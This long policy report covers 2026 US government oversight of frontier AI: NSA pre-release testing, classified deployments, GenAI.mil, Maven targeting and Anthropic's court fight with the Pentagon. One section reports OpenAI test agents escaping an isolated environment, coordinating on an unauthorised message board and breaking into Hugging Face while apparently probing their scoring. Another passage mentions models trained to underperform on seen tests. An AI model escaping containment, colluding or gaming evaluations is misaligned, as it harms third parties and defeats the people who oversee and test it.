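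Other critics thought companies would not feel free to refuse. Their argument became stronger on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Two weeks later OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the request delayed OpenAI by about two weeks.

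In Lawfare, Adam Conner described the result as de facto licensing, a case he had made earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and drawn the obvious conclusion. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complaining of an "almost vibes-based system" run by a government that had not hired the experts it needed.

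The agencies had not finished building the order's process, so neither case went through it. The cases show that the government can pressure a developer without the NSA's system, but not how that system works. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution, and a company that wants government customers has little to gain from refusing a two-week delay.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the voluntary approach in August, arguing that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information. Flexibility can help when models change every few months, but it also means that developers can't know in advance what officials will ask for, as OpenAI found in June.

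### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had loosened their safeguards and placed them in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early reports described a single agent, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

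The order was already a month old, so the break-in cannot have caused it. The break-in may have influenced the rules that officials were then drafting, but they have not published those rules. It also made the order look incomplete. Early access is meant to reveal what a model can do before customers get it, but these agents did their damage while the company was still testing them internally, so a government test in the last 30 days before release would have come too late.

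In the autumn, CAISI published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST lists among its recent work. Developers do not have to follow it. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that no agreements followed the meeting. The AI Now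 Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists those five companies and Microsoft as taking part, but attending a briefing does not prove that a company has handed over a model.

The White House told developers the same day that open-weight models would not be part of the testing. This is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its report on GLM-5.2.

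The administration had commercial reasons for the exclusion. It wants people around the world to choose American open-weight models over cheap Chinese ones, and early testing would slow down only American developers, since DeepSeek is unlikely to volunteer. CAISI can still test open-weight models after release, but by then it can at most warn people.

It is also unclear whether the NSA has received any models through the framework. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models". He did not name any companies or say whether one had provided an unreleased system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

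Foreign governments also do not know how the framework applies to them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any would qualify as trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with them. That would seriously affect the British institute, which needs early access to do its work.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. More than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House asking for the text. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over smaller rivals that generally have not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It sought the framework, the legal authority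 behind it and the names of the companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News found nothing public on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement later that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined to hand over key documents around the end of October. By early December the administration had not published the framework, a list of covered models or the names of any trusted partners. The White House has also signed an Accord on Super Intelligence with six developers, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let those developers set up their own body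 for safety and security standards.

### Whether the NSA should be in charge

A developer can stay out of the framework, but it cannot stop the NSA from labelling its model, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, has pointed out. The benchmark is secret, and the order has no appeal procedure. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that even then, few people at the company may be able to check the results, because most of its staff lack security clearances.

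The label does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything, and a company can discuss a model with the government while still developing it. This is a reasonable defence of the order as long as the label has no other consequences. If officials also use the label to decide whether to restrict a model's export, the developer will have lost something important because of evidence it was not allowed to see.

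The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The order is badly worded on this point. It tells several agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but most commentators take it to mean that the director also rules on each model.

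The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's work. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days. The centres could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the benchmark in advance instead of reviewing every result.

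An outside check would also be useful because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, and so has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. It might prefer to restrict access to such a model for longer than public safety requires. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the secrecy would make this hard to detect.

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This argument is convincing for the benchmark, because developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen, and the tests may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. It is much less convincing for the list of participants or the rules for choosing partners, and the order requires secrecy only for the benchmark.

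CAISI's future is part of the same dispute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a 9 June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. He argued that CAISI's findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

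Any pause in CAISI's publishing was short or partial. CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and later published one on GLM-5.3 and joint work with the British institute. Reports on Chinese open-weight models reveal no American company's secrets, so the White House may have allowed those while holding back others. A detailed CAISI report on an American model tested before release, like the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would be better evidence that CAISI is free to publish.

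Many in the industry would rather deal with a civilian office. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration for a single point of contact in the Commerce Department, perhaps a reorganised AI Safety Institute. CAISI now has that role. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that CAISI's voluntary tests already met the government's needs without giving it a way to demand political favours. Companies also have a selfish reason to prefer CAISI, which has no power to punish them.

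The NSA knows more about real attacks than CAISI does, and it can test a model against secret methods. But hacking is only one of the dangers, and scientists and businesses outside government can't use results that are kept secret. The NSA and CAISI could share the work, with the NSA running the classified hacking tests and CAISI handling biology, chemistry and any tests whose results are safe to publish. This would not need a new law, because CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing and let experts from other agencies take part.

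## How agencies buy models and run them on classified networks

In the summer of 2026 the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, but the Pentagon's main AI portal still offered only Google's Gemini. A small team can test a new model, but before thousands of analysts can use it at work, their agency has to buy it, approve its security, install it and connect it to the agency's files. The agency then has to replace the model every few months with a better one.

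### Contracts

On 14 July 2025 CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). The contracts were for prototypes and ran for two years (Bowden 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). If the Pentagon spent the full amount, the four companies would together receive about $400 million a year.

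CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, such as finding a record, filling in a form and sending it to the right office. OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. xAI began selling its products to every other federal agency at the same time, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

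OpenAI and xAI had contracts by July 2025, but their chatbots did not reach the Pentagon's portal until 31 August 2026, more than 13 months later, so contracting was evidently not the slowest step. Claude was due to join them until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use.

### Security approval

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of a cloud service once so that agencies do not each have to start from scratch. It grades services Low, Moderate or High by how much damage a breach could do. FedRAMP (2025) quotes a critic who said that reviews often took 12 to 18 months for a new product and 4 to 12 months for a significant change to an existing one. At that speed, a developer would usually have replaced a model by the time an agency received it.

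In March 2025 FedRAMP introduced 20x, a quicker route to approval that relies more on automated checks. That August it gave priority to AI chatbots that could meet its requirements within two months, according to GSA (2025), which runs the programme. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, was first on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to get Low-level approval by early November. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it had reached the Moderate level, which gave agencies access to GPT-5.5.

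Agencies can get new models much faster once the service itself has approval. Civilian agencies had GPT-5.6 by 4 August (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), about four weeks after the Trump administration cleared the model for broad launch.

The Pentagon adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of its networks, sorts information into Impact Levels and decides which cloud services may hold information at each level. DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago. The table draws on DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*.

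| Impact Level | Information | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, with no special controls | FedRAMP Moderate; users connect over the ordinary internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | A monitored connection to the Pentagon's network; only US persons may handle the data |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As level 4, plus computers physically separate from those of customers outside the federal government |
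| 6 | Classified up to secret | A government-only cloud, either standing alone or connected to secret networks |

People in the field also call top-secret systems "Impact Level 7." The term is only semi-official, and DISA's guide covers nothing above secret.

According to ClearanceJobs, Katrina Mulligan told the Cipher Brief conference that about half of OpenAI's research team are not "US persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). These researchers can help build a model that the Pentagon uses, but if it gives an officer strange answers about controlled documents, they cannot look at those documents to find out why.

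A service that passes DISA's review receives a provisional authorisation. An office that wants to use the service then needs its own signed authority to operate. The office must also register how the software will communicate across the network, get the connection approved and appoint a team to watch for attacks. The Pentagon normally keeps the encryption keys so that the cloud company's employees cannot read the Pentagon's stored data.

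Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said in summer 2026 that getting an authority to operate could take up to two years (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). His office was trying out AI agents to write some of the paperwork. This should help where officials are waiting for documents, but it will not replace security testing. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a frontier model for the Pentagon was "arduous" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). DISA builds the computing environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

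### Installation

At levels 4 and 5, the developer or a cloud company sets up a separate copy of the model in a government data centre. On a classified network, the copy has to run without a connection to the developer. Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Microsoft announced the service in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it must have started some of the work before the release.

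The best-documented installation is at Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories. In January 2025, Los Alamos agreed with OpenAI to put the company's models on Venado, a supercomputer that it would share with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. That May, a company employee arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. This account comes from Keating's Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026).

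Scientists first used o3 for a wide range of research. Venado then moved to a classified network so they could also use the model for weapons work. The laboratory and NNSA (2025), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories, announced on 28 August that o3 was running there.

Mulligan called this speed "unheard of in government". It was quick compared with Microsoft's 18 months, partly because Los Alamos already had a suitable computer and people who knew how to run it. Even so, OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August. Three weeks later, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) still described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

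### Data and updates

A newly installed model does not contain the information in an agency's own files. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In an intelligence agency, the software also has to check what each person may see. Two analysts with the same clearance often have access to different material, and software that searched everything could reveal one analyst's sources to the other.

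The data are often hard to reach even for people who are allowed to see them. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the armed services and defence agencies 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. The Pentagon had first required such catalogues in May 2021. Hegseth also gave offices seven days to justify any refusal of a data request from CDAO.

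In the same strategy, Hegseth told CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board meets monthly and can waive any obstacle that is not a legal requirement. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model does something its users did not intend.

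That tradeoff is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts memos, because a person will read the memo before sending it, but much less so for an agent that can act on a network by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face, six months after Hegseth signed the strategy, showed what such agents can do.

The 30-day target is also much harder to meet on a classified network. Someone has to bring in the new weights, and security staff have to examine them. Agents that users built on the old model may then behave differently on the new one. Since the developer cannot see the classified network, the agency has to find and report any faults itself.

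### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff can use it for unclassified work, including controlled information up to level 5. They can upload files, search the web through a secure connection and build simple agents for repeated tasks.

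GenAI.mil gained users quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December and that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform had passed one million in early February, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). More than three million people are eligible to use it, so over half of them had tried it within seven months.

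ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). xAI had agreed to add Grok more than eight months earlier, around the time the portal opened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes the additions as part of an effort to bring AI into everyday military work.

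### Secret and top-secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some, such as Oracle, mainly supply the computers that run other companies' models.

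The agreements did not mean that all eight companies had models ready to use. Some were still settling the details, according to a spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon gave no dates or prices. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public (Warren 2026).

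That same month, Edwards wrote that GenAI.mil already hosted the companies' products at levels 6 and 7. Edwards appears to have confused this with the May agreements, since Stanley said in the same article that CDAO was still "looking at" taking the platform to higher classification levels.

Anthropic was not on the list, although Claude was already running on classified networks as part of software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* says Anthropic was the first company to enter classified work and OpenAI followed in 2026. That order may be right for the Pentagon, but OpenAI's model was on the weapons laboratories' classified network by August 2025.

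Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having several suppliers helps only if users can switch between them without rebuilding everything. Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries, received its first dedicated AI budget in 2026 and is spending part of it on systems that can swap one model for another. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the systems should be able to run even a Chinese open-source model if operators needed one.

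Agencies were still planning how to use AI on their most sensitive networks. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, set up a task force to study how to run commercial models safely on top-secret systems. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report, a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. These networks hold some of the most valuable intelligence for analysts to search, and a leak from them would do the most damage.

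### The cost of a two-month delay

The Pentagon and OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version for defence staff. In mid-June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, and neither side publicly explained the delay.

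The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If "early July" means 7 July, ChatGPT was 55 days late, and the best score would have risen by about 2.1 points (14 × 55/365) in that time. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the rise during other delays.

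| Delay | Days | Advance of the frontier (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's target for new models | 30 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from the expected date to launch | 55 | 2.1 |
| o3, from public release to the Los Alamos announcement | 134 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from announcement to launch | 203 | 7.8 |
| An authority to operate that takes two years | 730 | 28 |

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points that November, five more than the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The two-month delay was therefore equivalent to less than half of that five-point gain, while a two-year delay would be equivalent to more than five times the gain.

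These figures measure how much the best models improved, not what Pentagon employees lost. The employees had Gemini throughout, so they lost only whatever ChatGPT would have done better. The Pentagon's launch announcement did not name the model behind its version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI installed its newest model in August, users lost two months of access but were up to date afterwards. If it installed the model it had prepared for July, they started about two points behind and would stay behind until the next update.

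The calculation also assumes steady progress, but models improve in jumps. A two-month period can bring no new record or more than one. An extra point on the index may make no difference to someone summarising a supply report, which models could already do well. A delay matters much more in hacking, where a new model may find weaknesses that the previous one missed, and an adversary may get the new model first.

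### Everyday work and the evidence that models help

Most of the known uses are office work. The Department of War describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI suggested to Nextgov/FCW that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance records, and Northern Command could use it to plan disaster relief. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing. CDAO has also moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for the department's policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

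The Pentagon said in the May announcement that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days", and CDAO later repeated the claim word for word with a higher user count. Neither text names a task or explains how anyone measured the time saved.

User counts are weak evidence of useful work because they include everyone who has ever logged in. Hegseth had told all staff to log in, writing that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to Joint Base San Antonio. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per person in 23 weeks, or fewer than two a week. Late joiners lower the average, but some people must use GenAI.mil many times a day, so many others can hardly be using it at all.

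The number of agents is even less clear. In May the Pentagon said staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Two months later Stanley said there were more than 100,000 custom agents. He may have left out agents that people had tried once and abandoned, but the Pentagon has not published a definition.

In his strategy, Hegseth asked for measures of both usage and "mission impact", and said that future funding for AI projects would depend largely on them. The announcements have included plenty of usage figures but no measures of mission impact. If that continues, the department could end up funding a tool because people use it, even though it ordered them to.

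Warren complained in her letter that the Pentagon had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success. This is slightly unfair, since the May announcement also claimed time savings, but her main point holds. She asked Hegseth how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task, and how it checks targeting information that AI produces.

An uplift study of office work would have to count people's mistakes as well as their time, including the time they spend checking answers, because GenAI.mil reminds users to check everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard tests of this kind and should measure people and models together. It cites a DARPA air combat project in which test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they did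 not trust its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that a test of the software alone would have missed.

Auditors have mostly studied whether agencies were ready to use AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general looked at what was holding back adoption. Neither audit measured whether analysts did better work with a language model.

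The evidence about classified use comes mainly from officials' statements. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand for o3 was overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it", according to extracts that van der Weij posted on the forum LessWrong. Scientists at a weapons laboratory are demanding users, so their enthusiasm is some evidence that the model is useful. But their dependence on it doesn't prove that their results have improved, and it could become a problem if they stop noticing the model's mistakes.

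The NSA has not published how many weaknesses Mythos found in American military networks, or how many its own specialists would have missed. In September 2026, David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, spoke mostly about future uses of AI in intelligence analysis. He expected it to help analysts sort through intercepted data "much more quickly" than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

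### Maven in the war with Iran

The most serious military use of these systems has been in choosing targets. Project Maven, the drone video programme that Google left, now combines many kinds of intelligence to help officers find and select them. Palantir supplies Maven's main software, and Claude was part of the system when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

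Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to press reports citing American officials, that strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

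Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building. The error would then have begun with the people who keep the records, but a faster system would give everyone else less time to catch it. Claude may have played no part in the error, since Maven also uses older kinds of AI to analyse images.

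A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not prove that the checks were careless. Many officers work at once, and if 50 of them had shared the job, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Planners had also probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The rate also does not show that Maven made the campaign more effective, because that depends on whether the targets were the right ones.

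Investigators would need to know how old the information about the school was, whether Maven displayed that information's date, and what the officer who approved the strike saw. In late June, before these questions had been publicly answered, the Pentagon extended this use of AI by launching Agent Network, a project meant to shorten the time between finding a target and a commander's decision.

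## Who decides what the military may do with a company's model

The day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, which was part of Maven. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and the Pentagon would not accept any limits beyond those set by law.

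### How a developer can limit a customer

Anthropic's contracts limited how the Pentagon could use its models. A developer can also restrict customers through how it trains a model, software that monitors their use, and control of the computers the model runs on. These other methods are much less effective once a copy of the model is inside a military network.

The written limits form a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Anthropic policy that applied to the Pentagon's work in January 2026. It was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic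 could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it had to trust the department to follow the policy.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and that training stays in the weights wherever the model is deployed. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. A health official's questions about dangerous germs can look much like a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. National security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov.

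On Anthropic's commercial service, monitoring software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

A developer has the most control when customers use a model on the developer's own computers, because it can change the model or cut off a customer at any time. But Anthropic gave each Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and after that could not access it, change it or switch it off. Anthropic could not send small updates either, because each new version of Claude is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic could stop supplying newer models, but this would affect the Pentagon only gradually.

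### The two limits

The limits caused no trouble at first. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won its contract for up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

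Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. No agency had enough analysts to study the movements of millions of people, but a model could do it cheaply with no change in the law.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for them. That objection should weaken as models improve, while his objection to surveillance should get stronger.

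Both limits are vague. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. It requires weapons to leave commanders appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review many new systems. For decades, Navy ships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

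Somebody therefore has to decide whether a particular use breaks the rule. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. But if Michael's account is accurate, an officer in an emergency might have had to call Anthropic for permission, and it is easy to see why the Pentagon called this a veto.

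The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic wanted that promise in the contract, but the Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to hold it to anything stricter than the law.

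### The ban

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

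Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced on social media that agencies must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon supplier, from renting computers to Anthropic.

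Civilian agencies obeyed at once. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

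In court the government dropped most of its technical case, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. This concern has some basis, because testers cannot inspect a model's weights as an engineer inspects a circuit board, and a hostile developer could plant a fault in any new version. But every developer has the same opportunity, and a company's open refusal to sell a product for two purposes is poor evidence that it would secretly sabotage that product.

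Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the designation because it implied that Anthropic was essential rather than dangerous. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that is a good reason to worry about its supply chain. It is harder to reconcile the designation with an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation. The email included new contract language, and in it Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here".

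### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A military purchasing law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
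| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

The split in the spring kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

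The Washington judges had been reluctant to interfere during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI.

In August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

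A month later the Washington court upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with them about whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

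The wording of the two laws may help explain the different results. It is difficult to call an American company an adversary for negotiating hard, but "any person" can include a supplier with no hostile intent. Anthropic argues that reading "any person" this way gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

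Other technology companies are worried too. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the majority's ruling against the company troubling and predicts more uncertainty for contractors. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one outside brief for the Pentagon and 15 for Anthropic on 22 April alone, including one from 149 former judges.

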